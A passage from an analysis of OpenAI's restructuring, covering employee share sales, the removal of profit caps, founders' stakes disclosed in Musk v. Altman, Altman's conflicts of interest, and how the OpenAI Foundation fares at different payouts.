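| Late 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | $10 million | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million | Thrive, SoftBank and others |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Not known | OpenAI itself |

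The first row comes from Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. OpenAI held another sale in early 2024.

Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell units for $210 each in the late 2024 sale. To be eligible, they must have received their units more than two years earlier. OpenAI had previously made it harder for former staff to take part in sales and penalized those who joined competitors, but it loosened those rules after criticism.

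The price of a unit roughly doubled between that sale and the next, from $210 to about $430, while OpenAI's headline valuation more than tripled. The growth in the valuation therefore substantially overstates how much an employee's existing units gained. New investors' money and new grants to staff presumably account for much of the difference.

The buyers in October 2025 included the investment firms Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and MGX, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025). OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, up from an original target of $6 billion, and staff sold about two thirds of the authorized amount. Newsio (2025) cites a person briefed on internal discussions who said the company saw the low participation as a vote of confidence. That may be so, but the limit of $30 million per person also stopped the largest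 holders from selling more.

OpenAI had tripled that limit from $10 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* says investors asked for the increase, and Moneywise says the old limit had frustrated top researchers and engineers; both could easily be true.

More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them reached the limit. Tech Brew's average of about $11 million per qualifying employee is really the average per seller. The 75 took $2.25 billion, a third of the total, so the others averaged at most about $8 million each. Holdings must be more uneven than sales, because the limit restricted the top sellers and some of them still had shares left. OpenAI employed about 4,000 people in 2025, and the two-year rule excluded most of those who had joined since ChatGPT appeared. Counting founders' stakes as staff holdings would widen the range further.

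In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. If OpenAI then cancelled them, the staff's stake fell by about 0.7 percentage points and everyone else's rose slightly. The price matched the March valuation. Three months later new investors paid about 45 percent more per share, so the sellers gave up roughly $3 billion in paper gains, which went to the remaining shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation.

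### Donating shares

Staff could also give their shares to charity, but only when OpenAI opened a donation window, as it did in 2021 and 2022. At the time of the early 2024 tender offer, it told staff to expect another window soon, then put the plan on hold. The window opened in November 2025, after the conversion. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) dates the promise to the SoftBank sale instead, a mistake that The Verge corrected in Field's article.

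Donors had less time to decide than the 20 business days a tender offer requires, although OpenAI strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser first. Some had fewer units left to give because they had not known a window was coming. Field also reports that OpenAI had used the prospect of donating equity to recruit people. Its rival Anthropic offers to match such gifts one for one, for up to a quarter of an employee's grant.

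The Currency reports that some of those who had sold the full $30 million put remaining shares into donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend later where the money should go. Donors also avoid capital gains tax, which would take a large part of the value of units that have risen tenfold or more. How much staff donated isn't public. This part of the gain left private hands, but it went to causes the donors chose rather than to OpenAI's nonprofit.

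### The $1.5 million average

OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore (2026) calls this the highest of any technology startup. Google's average before its listing was about a sixth of that, adjusted for inflation. OpenAI's total comes to $6 billion, or 46.2 percent of revenue, which is consistent with the $13.07 billion of revenue in its audited accounts.

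This figure measures a cost to the company. Under the usual accounting rules, a company values stock when it grants it and spreads that value over the time staff take to earn the stock. Someone who joined in 2020 and became rich when OpenAI's value rose therefore hardly affects the 2025 average. The figure excludes both the gain from lifting the cap and the money staff made in tender offers. Because it is an average, it is also a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, and Futurism points out that it probably leaves out janitors and security officers who work for contractors.

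The average may even be lower than what staff received. Companies generally don't record the cost of double-trigger RSUs until the second trigger occurs, so a listing could bring a large charge for work employees have already done.

OpenAI's stock pay was rising long before the conversion. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that it grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, or 119 percent of that year's revenue. Writing after Meta had hired away several OpenAI researchers, Muppidi warned that higher awards would further dilute investors' stakes.

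### How much came from lifting the cap

Current and former employees as a group took longer than Microsoft to pass their old profit cap. The stock they held at the conversion was worth $80 billion then, about half of their $150 billion cap. At the November 2026 price it would be worth $169 billion, which is $19 billion over the cap. Microsoft's excess, calculated the same way, is $194 billion. If the employees' cap rose by 20 percent a year, as Microsoft's did, their stock would not exceed it.

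The gain from lifting the caps must be at least as large when counted person by person as when calculated for employees as a group, and is probably a good deal larger. A long-serving engineer may have been far above a personal cap while a recent hire was far below one, and in a group total the recent hire's unused room under the cap offsets the engineer's excess.

An employee's cap depended on the price at which OpenAI granted the units. The multiple is uncertain. Outsiders often cited ten times the value at grant, while Sacra says the earliest employees had a cap of 100 times. Suppose two employees each received units worth $500,000, capped at ten times that value, or $5 million. The early joiner got hers in early 2023, when the tender offer valued OpenAI at about $27 billion. The late joiner got his in late 2024, at $210 a unit.

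| | Early joiner | Late joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Value at grant | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cap | $5 million | $5 million |
| Shares at the conversion | $6.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Shares in March 2026 | $8.8 million | $1.7 million |
| Shares in November 2026 | $12.7 million | $2.4 million |
| Excess over the cap in November 2026 | $7.7 million | Nothing |

The early joiner's column assumes that her units had risen twelvefold by the conversion, in line with the estimate for investors who bought at that price in 2023. The late joiner's column assumes that one unit became one share.

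The old terms would have limited the early joiner's profit to $4.5 million, which is $7.7 million less than his actual profit of $12.2 million. The late joiner could have made all of his profit so far under the old terms. His shares would be worth $5 million only when OpenAI was worth about $2.6 trillion.

The late joiner still gained something, because his shares could one day be worth far more than $5 million. At the November price they were worth about $1,020 each. If buyers paid that price because they saw a one-in-five chance that a share would be worth $5,100, and otherwise nothing, his old units would have been worth $420 each, because they could never have paid more than $2,100. Lifting the cap would then have given him about $1.4 million of his $2.4 million. On the same odds, the early joiner's old claim would have been worth $1 million, and lifting the cap would have given her $11.7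 million.

The disputed multiple matters even more for somebody hired in 2019. If staff units rose as much as the middle estimate for Khosla Ventures' stake, a grant worth $100,000 that year had grown to about $12 million by March 2026. Lifting the cap added $2 million of that if the cap was 100 times the grant's original value, or $11 million if it was ten times.

The October 2025 sale suggests that buyers no longer expected the caps to limit their returns. On the ten-times assumption, the early joiner's units could not have paid more than about $400 each, but buyers paid $430. Either they expected OpenAI to lift the cap or the ten-times figure is wrong. Buyers also seem to have paid the same price for all units, though a unit close to its cap should have been worth less than one further from it. So some staff probably received much of their gain from the cap's removal in cash, nearly a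 month before OpenAI removed it.

### Whether staff had a claim to more

The case for letting employees gain is that they built the models and ChatGPT, and accepted units that would pay nothing unless OpenAI made a profit. Rivals could offer them ordinary, uncapped stock. OpenAI justifies the new structure partly by the need to "attract and retain the talent" for its mission.

Staff also gave something up. According to figures in testimony by Musk's expert, their pool would have collected $150 billion of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out under the old terms. Their new stake of 26 percent, which includes the new stock pool, would collect only about $72 billion of that amount. Microsoft, before dilution, kept nearly the same percentage that it had of the capped claims, so most of the nonprofit's new stake came out of the percentages held by staff and the first backers. Staff may have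 lost less than these figures suggest, though, because OpenAI may never have granted all the units that the $150 billion covered.

The argument against lifting the caps for staff is that they had agreed to a limit. OpenAI disclosed the terms when they joined, and they accepted that its mission came before their financial stake. Zvi argues that the nonprofit held most of the rights to future profits before the conversion, and compares the outcome to a mugger settling for half of the victim's money. On this view, staff had agreed to work for capped units, and a tenfold return on $500,000 already compensated them for a great deal of risk.

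Retention is a good reason for generous new grants, and OpenAI set aside 10 percent of the company for them. It is a weaker reason for lifting the cap on units that people had already earned, and it can't justify former employees' gains, since OpenAI no longer needed to keep them. OpenAI could have left the old caps in place and given current staff more new stock. This would have been awkward, because colleagues would have held stock on different terms and the older units would still have prevented a simple listing. But it would have left more for the nonprofit if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

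## Brockman, Sutskever and Altman

OpenAI's largest individual fortunes became public in May 2026, when three of its founders testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever each hold shares worth billions of dollars. Sam Altman, who runs the company, says he holds almost no shares.

### Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May. Questioned by Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, he first acknowledged that his stake was worth more than $20 billion and then agreed it was "closer to $30 billion", according to Quartz. A $30 billion stake is about 3.5 percent of the company at the March valuation of $852 billion. If he has kept all his shares, they are worth about $43 billion at the November price.

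Brockman invested none of his own money, AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports. In 2015 he emailed Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, to ask for a donation to the new laboratory, and wrote that he would give $100,000 himself. He admitted in court that he never did, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026).

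Brockman said he received the stake in 2018 and took no part in the board vote that approved it (Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026)). OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, but Altman was already circulating draft terms for it in August 2018. Nobody has made public how the other directors decided the size of Brockman's grant.

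Molo emphasized a line from Brockman's private journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge's January order, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), dates the entry to September 2017. Local News Matters dates it to August 2017, and Sherwood News to August 2018. August 2018 can't be right, because Brockman was weighing whether to accept Musk's terms for running OpenAI when he wrote the entry, and Musk had left the board by February 2018.

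The founders were arguing at the time about how to set up a for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever had proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11 percent for each of themselves. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he was committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He told the jury that by $1 billion he had meant an outcome that would make all the work worthwhile.

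Molo pointed out that Brockman had received $30 billion and asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back. Brockman struggled to answer, then conceded that he had not, Local News Matters reports. According to Sherwood News, Brockman also said that he had asked Altman how to donate money and that Altman had promised to get back to him.

He also defended the stake, saying that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" and that in 2018 there had been no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026)). Asked about his duty to humanity, he replied that OpenAI had created the best-funded nonprofit in history.

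The journal is good evidence that Brockman had a personal fortune in mind while he was helping to choose OpenAI's structure, but he wrote it before the caps existed, so it is weak evidence about them. His point about 2018 is a fair defense of the original grant, but that grant was capped, and OpenAI removed the cap seven years later, when its success was no longer in doubt.

### How much of the fortune depends on lifting the cap

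Molo's $29 billion figure is the difference between the value of Brockman's stake and a number in his journal. It does not measure what Brockman gained when the cap was lifted, which cannot be calculated because his cap is unknown.

OpenAI did not state a cap for founders or staff when it announced the scheme in 2019. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) mentions a cap of ten times for staff units, but also says that OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. Brockman paid nothing for his units, so his cap must have been either a fixed sum or a multiple of their value when he received them, and that value isn't public either.

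If his units grew about 120-fold by March 2026, as Khosla Ventures' 2019 stake did on the middle estimate, they were worth about $250 million at the start. A cap of ten times that would be $2.5 billion, and a cap of 100 times, Sacra's figure for the earliest employees, would be $25 billion.

A third approach starts from the $150 billion ceiling for the whole staff pool. Brockman's shares were worth about $20.5 billion at the conversion, roughly a quarter of the $80 billion in stock that staff reportedly held, if that figure includes the founders. The same share of the ceiling would be about $38 billion.

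| Brockman's cap, if it was | Most he could collect | Excess of his $30 billion over the cap | Gain if OpenAI is a one-in-five bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the value at grant | $2.5 billion | $27.5 billion | $29.5 billion |
| 100 times the value at grant | $25 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| A proportional part of the staff ceiling | $38 billion | Nothing | $22 billion |

The third column subtracts the cap from the value of the shares. Like the late joiner example, the last column assumes a one-in-five chance of a payout five times the March valuation, and otherwise nothing. Brockman's shares would pay $150 billion in the good case. His old units would have stopped at the cap, so even with a $38 billion cap they would have been worth less than $8 billion at the time.

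The odds are invented, and the old claim would have been worth more if the staff's caps rose every year as Microsoft's did. But OpenAI's price surely rests on the hope of payouts far above today's value. On that view, lifting the cap probably accounts for most of Brockman's $30 billion, even if his cap was generous. If OpenAI instead settles at a value of about $852 billion, the third column applies, and lifting the cap accounts for anywhere from none to nearly all of the $30 billion.

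### Sutskever's $7 billion

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified a week after Brockman. His stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That rise is close to the 46 percent increase in OpenAI's share price between the conversion and March, so he seems to have sold little in between. At the November 2026 price, the stake would be worth about $10 billion.

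In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman proposed equal shares for themselves, but Brockman's holding is now about four times as large as Sutskever's. The testimony doesn't explain the difference. Sutskever left in 2024, and he may have lost unvested units, sold some units earlier or received a smaller grant.

Sutskever's cap is also unknown. If it were a proportional part of the staff ceiling, it would be about $9 billion, an amount the value of his shares passed only this autumn. The retention argument is weakest for him, because he had been running a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, for more than a year when the cap was lifted.

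### Altman's missing equity

Altman has said repeatedly that he has no direct stake in OpenAI. Under the old structure, OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman all sat on the board in 2019, and not having a stake left Altman freer to vote than the other two.

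Altman told the jury that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Bloomberg does not specify which companies those interests were in. They may include the share of his family fund that he gave Brockman in 2017, so the remark is not good evidence that Altman once owned part of OpenAI.

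In September 2024, while OpenAI was planning its restructuring, reports circulated that Altman might receive 7 percent of the company. Board chair Bret Taylor acknowledged that the directors had discussed giving him equity, but said they had not discussed specific numbers or made a decision, according to Fortune (2024). At OpenAI's $157 billion valuation the next month, 7 percent would have been worth about $11 billion.

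Jody Thelander, who runs a pay consultancy, told Fortune that 7 percent would be in line with what people in similar positions get. Her data put the median stake at around 6.5 percent for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. The comparison favors Altman a little, because such founders usually get their shares when the company is worth next to nothing, and 6.5 percent is what they have left after years of dilution. Altman would have been receiving a new stake in a company already among the world's most valuable start-ups.

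OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025 without granting Altman equity. He therefore gained nothing directly when the caps were lifted, and on the evidence so far his position cost the charity nothing.

Altman has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he used to run. One of Y Combinator's funds backed OpenAI in 2019, and Altman confirmed in court that he still has some exposure through it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called this exposure a "tiny, tiny sliver" in an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026.

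Nobody has published how much Altman held through the Y Combinator fund. That fund and the other small first-round investors put in about $56 million between them, which would have grown to about $7 billion by March 2026 if it grew as much as Khosla's investment did under the middle estimate. Even a 1 percent share of that would be worth $70 million, though this is far less than Brockman's stake. Altman may also have gained slightly from the removal of the fund's cap.

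In the same interview Altman said that going without equity had been a mistake. He said it had become a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think about the world that way. He said he has no more possessions he wants to buy, and wishes he had just taken the stock. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", then called the job the most interesting and important in the world.

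He may well be right about the effect on trust. A chief executive who owns 5 percent of a company has an obvious reason to want it to do well. With Altman, people have looked for a motive elsewhere, including in his many other investments.

### Helion, Cerebras and the family fund

Altman put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report cited in the House Oversight Committee's 8 May letter to Altman (2026). According to the report, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the deal because they worried their messages might end up in court.

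A new valuation of $35 billion for Helion would have added about $290 million to Altman's paper wealth for every 1 percent of the company he owned. OpenAI would have supplied the money that set the price, and he had no direct stake in OpenAI to lose if the price was too high. He left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

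Owning OpenAI shares would have reduced this conflict for Altman but not removed it. Suppose he owned 7 percent of OpenAI and 10 percent of Helion, and OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million. His OpenAI shares would lose $7 million and his Helion shares would gain $10 million.

In its letter, the committee requested information and made no findings. Its chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He also asked about the audit committee that OpenAI's board set up, after Altman's return in 2023, to review such conflicts. The directors who had removed Altman reportedly knew so little about his investments that they couldn't tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals.

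Brockman has similar ties. He owns part of Helion, and he held shares in the chip maker Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. OpenAI has since agreed to spend heavily on Cerebras chips. He also had a financial interest in CoreWeave, another OpenAI supplier. According to Sherwood News, Brockman testified that he took part in discussions of the Cerebras and CoreWeave deals and believed he had told Shivon Zilis, then a director, about his holdings.

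Brockman also has a percentage of Altman's family fund, a share worth $10 million when Altman gave it to him in 2017. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, learned of this from Altman and warned Musk by email that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When Musk's lawyer pressed Brockman in court on whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

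The fund could explain why Brockman sided with Altman, but his OpenAI stake is a much larger incentive. Even if his interest in the fund had grown a hundredfold, it would be worth $1 billion, a thirtieth of his OpenAI stake. None of these outside holdings is a gain from lifting the cap, because they make money through what OpenAI buys and whom it invests in, as they would have under the old structure.

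### What a grant to Altman would cost

OpenAI could still give Altman shares. As with the free stake discussed for the government, no cash would come in. If the grant gives him a fraction *g* of the enlarged total, every existing holder's stake loses that same fraction of its value:

loss = *g* × value of the holder's stake

At a valuation of $852 billion, 1 percent of OpenAI is worth $8.5 billion and 7 percent is worth $59.6 billion, about twice Brockman's stake. The table uses ownership shares from after the March 2026 round.

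| Block of shares | Before | Cost of a 1% grant | Cost of a 7% grant | Percentage after a 7% grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 22.3%, $190 billion | $1.9 billion | $13.3 billion | 20.7% |
| Microsoft, from the conversion | 23.1%, $197 billion | $2.0 billion | $13.8 billion | 21.5% |
| Staff and other investors, from the conversion | 40.3%, $343 billion | $3.4 billion | $24.0 billion | 37.5% |
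| Sold in March 2026 | 14.3%, $122 billion | $1.2 billion | $8.5 billion | 13.3% |
| Altman | None | Gains $8.5 billion | Gains $59.6 billion | 7.0% |

The Foundation would lose about 22 cents of each dollar that Altman received, whereas it lost everything that investors and staff, as a group, gained from lifting the caps. A grant to Altman would also cost Microsoft, SoftBank and the employees money, so they would have their own reason to resist a large one.

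The calculation assumes that OpenAI issues new shares. It could instead use shares from the stock pool it set aside for staff in 2025, which was worth about $73 billion at the March price. The percentages in the table probably include that pool already, so they wouldn't change at first. But a 7 percent stake would use up more than four fifths of the pool, and OpenAI would presumably have to refill it with new shares, diluting everyone's stake.

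Stock options would cost less than shares. If Altman had received options on 7 percent of the company at the March price, he would have gained only from growth after March. By November, he could have exercised them for a gain of about $27 billion, while the same number of shares would have been worth about $86 billion. A board could also make a grant depend on his staying for some years or reaching certain targets. There is no public sign of any such plan.

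### What a prospectus must disclose

A stock market listing would settle some of these questions, because the public prospectus must follow Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects a listing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments and OpenAI's deals with related parties.

The rules require three things that matter here:

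- A table of who owns the company. It must name every director, the chief executive, the finance chief, the three other best-paid executives and anyone with more than 5 percent. It must also give a total for all directors and executive officers together.
- The pay of those top executives, including the value of any shares or options granted to them during the year.
- Any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer or a close relative has a material interest, even an indirect one. The company must normally give the person's name and the value of the interest.

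The ownership table would list Altman because he is chief executive. It might omit his exposure through Y Combinator, because it counts shares that a person can vote or sell, and someone with a passive interest in a fund usually can't vote or sell the fund's shares. The table would have to include any later grant to him.

Brockman owns less than 5 percent, and the best-paid executives are ranked by recent pay, so a grant from 2018 wouldn't count. Unless he is a director, ranks among the best paid for other reasons or sells shares in the offering, his stake could be reported only as part of the group total. Sutskever has left and owns less than 1 percent, so he needn't be listed at all.

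The third rule would cover a Helion or Cerebras deal if Altman's or Brockman's interest in it was large enough to matter to investors. None of the three rules requires OpenAI to publish the caps on units that no longer exist, so Brockman's cap may stay unknown even after the company goes public.

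## How the charity fares at different company values

The OpenAI Foundation exchanged its residual claim for 26 percent of the shares. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out.

### The break-even point

Let *V* be the total that OpenAI ever pays to its owners, and *C* the sum of everyone else's caps. If the nonprofit stood last in line, it would have received nothing while *V* was below *C*, and *V* − *C* above that. It now receives 26 percent of *V*, before dilution. The two amounts are equal when

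*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*

which rearranges to

*V* = *C* / 0.74

The charity does better with its shares than it would have with its old claim only if the payout is below a break-even point. If the caps added up to $500 billion, that point is about $676 billion, at which the charity gets $176 billion either way. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, the break-even point is about $1.35 trillion.

| OpenAI pays out | Charity now (26%) | Charity before, with caps of $500 billion | Charity before, with caps of $1 trillion |
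|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $65 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $500 billion | Nothing |
| $2 trillion | $520 billion | $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $9 trillion |

The charity gains at most 26 percent of *C*, or $130 billion with caps of $500 billion, when the payout exactly equals the caps. There is no limit to what it can lose, because it used to receive all of every dollar above the caps and now receives 26 cents.

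New share sales have since diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22 percent. Using 22 percent in the formula would make the shares look worse than they are, because the buyers' money should make a larger payout possible. Under the old structure, those buyers would also presumably have had capped claims, paid before the nonprofit's.

### How large *C* was

The best-documented caps are Microsoft's $92 billion and the staff's $150 billion. Schizer also counts the first-round investors and about $6 billion for the nonprofit itself, for a total of $275 billion. The investors and staff could therefore collect at most $269 billion, which puts the break-even payout at only $363 billion.

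That is probably too low, because it covers only the claims that existed in 2023. Zvi thinks Levine's similar estimate of $272 billion was low even when Levine made it, and that the equity OpenAI has sold since must also be counted. Without the conversion, investors in 2024 and 2025 would have put in about $26.6 billion. If their undisclosed caps were six times their investment, *C* rises to about $429 billion and the break-even to $579 billion.

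The annual increases matter more. The next table starts with the 2023 caps and raises them by 20 percent every January from 2025. It ignores inflation and assumes that OpenAI pays nobody until the year shown, then pays everyone at once.

| Year of payout | *C* if only Microsoft's cap rises | Break-even | *C* if every cap rises | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $368 billion | $497 billion | $558 billion | $754 billion |
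| 2031 | $507 billion | $685 billion | $964 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2036 | $997 billion | $1.35 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 2040 | $1.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $6.7 trillion |

Both $500 billion and $1 trillion are realistic values for *C*. The longer OpenAI takes to make its money, the better the conversion looks for the charity.

If the nonprofit had been entitled to a slice of the profits from the beginning, the charity's gain at low payouts would be smaller, but the break-even point would be the same as long as the slice was under 26 percent. By the time payouts reach *C* / 0.74, everyone else has hit their caps in either case, and the nonprofit gets the rest. In Schizer's breakdown, the slice is about 2 percent, which would reduce the charity's gain at a payout of $250 billion from about $65 billion to about $60 billion.

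With a slice above 26 percent, the charity would have lost at every payout. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 again answers "No" to the question about controlled entities, and Chan Loui reads that answer as allowing any slice up to 50 percent. But Schizer was describing a specific agreement, and no public evidence points to a slice above 26 percent.

### What the share price implies

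OpenAI's latest price, $1.25 trillion in November 2026, is well above the break-even point for caps of $500 billion and just below the one for caps of $1 trillion. But the price is only an average over possible values of *V*, so this comparison isn't enough to determine the charity's result.

OpenAI was priced at $500 billion at the time of the conversion. If the caps were also $500 billion, three futures would justify that price, ignoring the wait for returns.

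| What lies ahead for OpenAI | Charity's shares, today | Charity's old claim, today | Result for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | $130 billion | Nothing | Gains $130 billion |
| An even chance of $1 trillion or nothing | $130 billion | $250 billion | Loses $120 billion |
| One chance in ten of $5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $130 billion | $450 billion | Loses $320 billion |

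The price is the same in every row, so the price alone can't settle whether the charity gained.

Even a small chance of extreme success can make lifting the caps a loss for the charity on average. Suppose OpenAI will pay out either $400 billion or $10 trillion. The charity gains $104 billion in the first case and loses $6.9 trillion in the second, so it loses on average if the chance of the second is more than about 1.5 percent. Doubling the caps to $1 trillion raises that threshold only to 1.6 percent.

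With those two outcomes, a price of $500 billion implies a 1 percent chance of the $10 trillion payout, and the charity is about $31 billion ahead. A price of $1.25 trillion implies a chance of nearly 9 percent, and the charity is about $516 billion behind. The two outcomes are invented, but if the conversion was fair at the 2025 price, it should look worse for the charity as OpenAI's prospects improve.

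Zvi argues that most of the money OpenAI makes across possible futures is profit beyond the first $1 trillion. If he is right, and the wait for those profits doesn't reduce their present value too much, the residual claim was worth more than half the company even with caps of $1 trillion. That would be about twice what the Foundation received. The size of the transfer depends mostly on his claim about profits, which he offers as a judgment rather than a calculation.

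A company can also fill the caps without extreme success, by earning steadily for decades. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates that OpenAI would need roughly $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. This assumes that investors require a 10 percent annual return and that growth then settles at 3 percent.

Suppose OpenAI pays out $100 billion in 2030 and 3 percent more each year after that. Fixed caps of $500 billion would be reached in 2034, and the nonprofit would receive everything paid out after that. Even with future payments discounted at 10 percent a year, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth 73 percent of the company just before payments began. With fixed caps of $1 trillion, it would be worth 56 percent.

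If every cap rose by 20 percent a year on whatever OpenAI hadn't yet paid, OpenAI would owe the other holders about $803 billion by 2030. That amount would grow by about $160 billion a year, faster than OpenAI could pay it down, so the nonprofit would never receive anything beyond its small capped claim. If only Microsoft's cap rose, the nonprofit would start collecting between 2034 and 2036, depending on whom OpenAI paid first. In this steady case, the nonprofit could have a claim on most of the company or a nearly worthless one, depending on which caps the clause raises, which is still unclear.

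OpenAI is a long way from paying out $100 billion a year. Deutscher reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. Rolfes found that OpenAI's results in early 2026 did not support the cash flow its valuation required.

### Who would receive the difference

At a payout of $10 trillion, with caps of $500 billion, the charity would have received $9.5 trillion under the old terms and now gets $2.6 trillion. The other $6.9 trillion goes to the other shareholders. Divided in proportion to their holdings at the conversion, it looks like this:

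| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Part of the $6.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | $2.5 trillion |
| Staff, through stock already issued | 16% | $1.5 trillion |
| Staff, through the pool for new awards | 10% | $0.9 trillion |
| Other investors | 21% | $2.0 trillion |

The split of the last 47 percent between staff and investors is an estimate. Each holder also gave up a different cap, but this would change the exact gains only a little because the caps are small compared with this payout. Greg Brockman's shares, about 4 percent of the company at the conversion, would pay him around $400 billion before dilution. Investors who bought in 2026 would also collect part of the money.

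### The $30.9 trillion scenario

The highest valuation of OpenAI in this debate is $30.9 trillion, from Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, in a passage that Zvi quotes. Lovely started with the work of Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who used standard economic models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1,250 trillion and $71,000 trillion worldwide. Lovely then used Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share to value the company at about 2.5 percent of the lower estimate.

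Lovely points out that under the old terms Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of the $30.9 trillion, and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. This is right for the original caps, since Microsoft's $92 billion cap is 0.3 percent of that value. If Microsoft's whole cap rose by 20 percent a year, it would pass 1 percent in January 2031 and reach about 2.7 percent in 2036, but the nonprofit would still have taken nearly everything. Its new 26 percent stake would be worth $8 trillion, about $22 trillion less than its old claim, whether the caps totaled $500 billion or $1 trillion.

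The scenario needs a lot to go right for OpenAI. The models have to still work in an economy that AGI has transformed, and OpenAI has to keep its share of the proceeds despite competitors and governments. Zvi, who is a critic of the conversion, calls the calculation "deeply silly", partly because additional profits are worth less and less. Lovely answers the charge that this is fantasy by saying that OpenAI itself encouraged such thinking. Altman once said that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe".

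OpenAI also warned that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI. If money matters much less by then, the charity's old claim would have paid the most in the futures where the charity could do the least with it. That is a good reason not to treat $22 trillion as the charity's loss, but the scenario still matters, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would be worth $22 billion before discounting for the wait.

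### The warrant

OpenAI says the Foundation will also receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above a set level on that date, the more equity the Foundation will get.

The condition depends on the share price, not the company's value. With the number of shares that existed in October 2025, a tenfold rise from that month's price would have valued the company at $5 trillion. Including the shares sold in 2026, the same rise would value it at about $5.9 trillion, and each further sale of shares will raise that figure. The share price has already slightly more than doubled, and it has to grow by about 12 percent a year from now to reach the tenfold mark on time.

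OpenAI says the warrant's payout depends on the share price at expiry, so the Foundation would gain nothing extra if the price peaked in 2035 and then fell back. Large dividends could also reduce the payout, because a company is worth less after it pays out its cash. Many warrants adjust for dividends, but OpenAI's public description doesn't mention dividends.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the formula that sets the number. Rolfes notes that investors therefore can't model how much it would dilute them. The Information, citing a person involved in the restructuring talks, reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached $5 trillion. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary warrant to buy shares at ten times the old price, which would be worth nothing when the share price first reached that level. Perhaps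 the Foundation can buy at a lower price once the milestone is met.

The warrant gives the charity nothing across the wide range of outcomes between the break-even point and the milestone. With caps of $500 billion, the charity is already $3.2 trillion worse off at a payout of $5 trillion, which is about where the warrant begins to pay. OpenAI says the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's at closing, so that claim depends partly on the warrant or on Microsoft selling shares.

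### The $167 billion valuation

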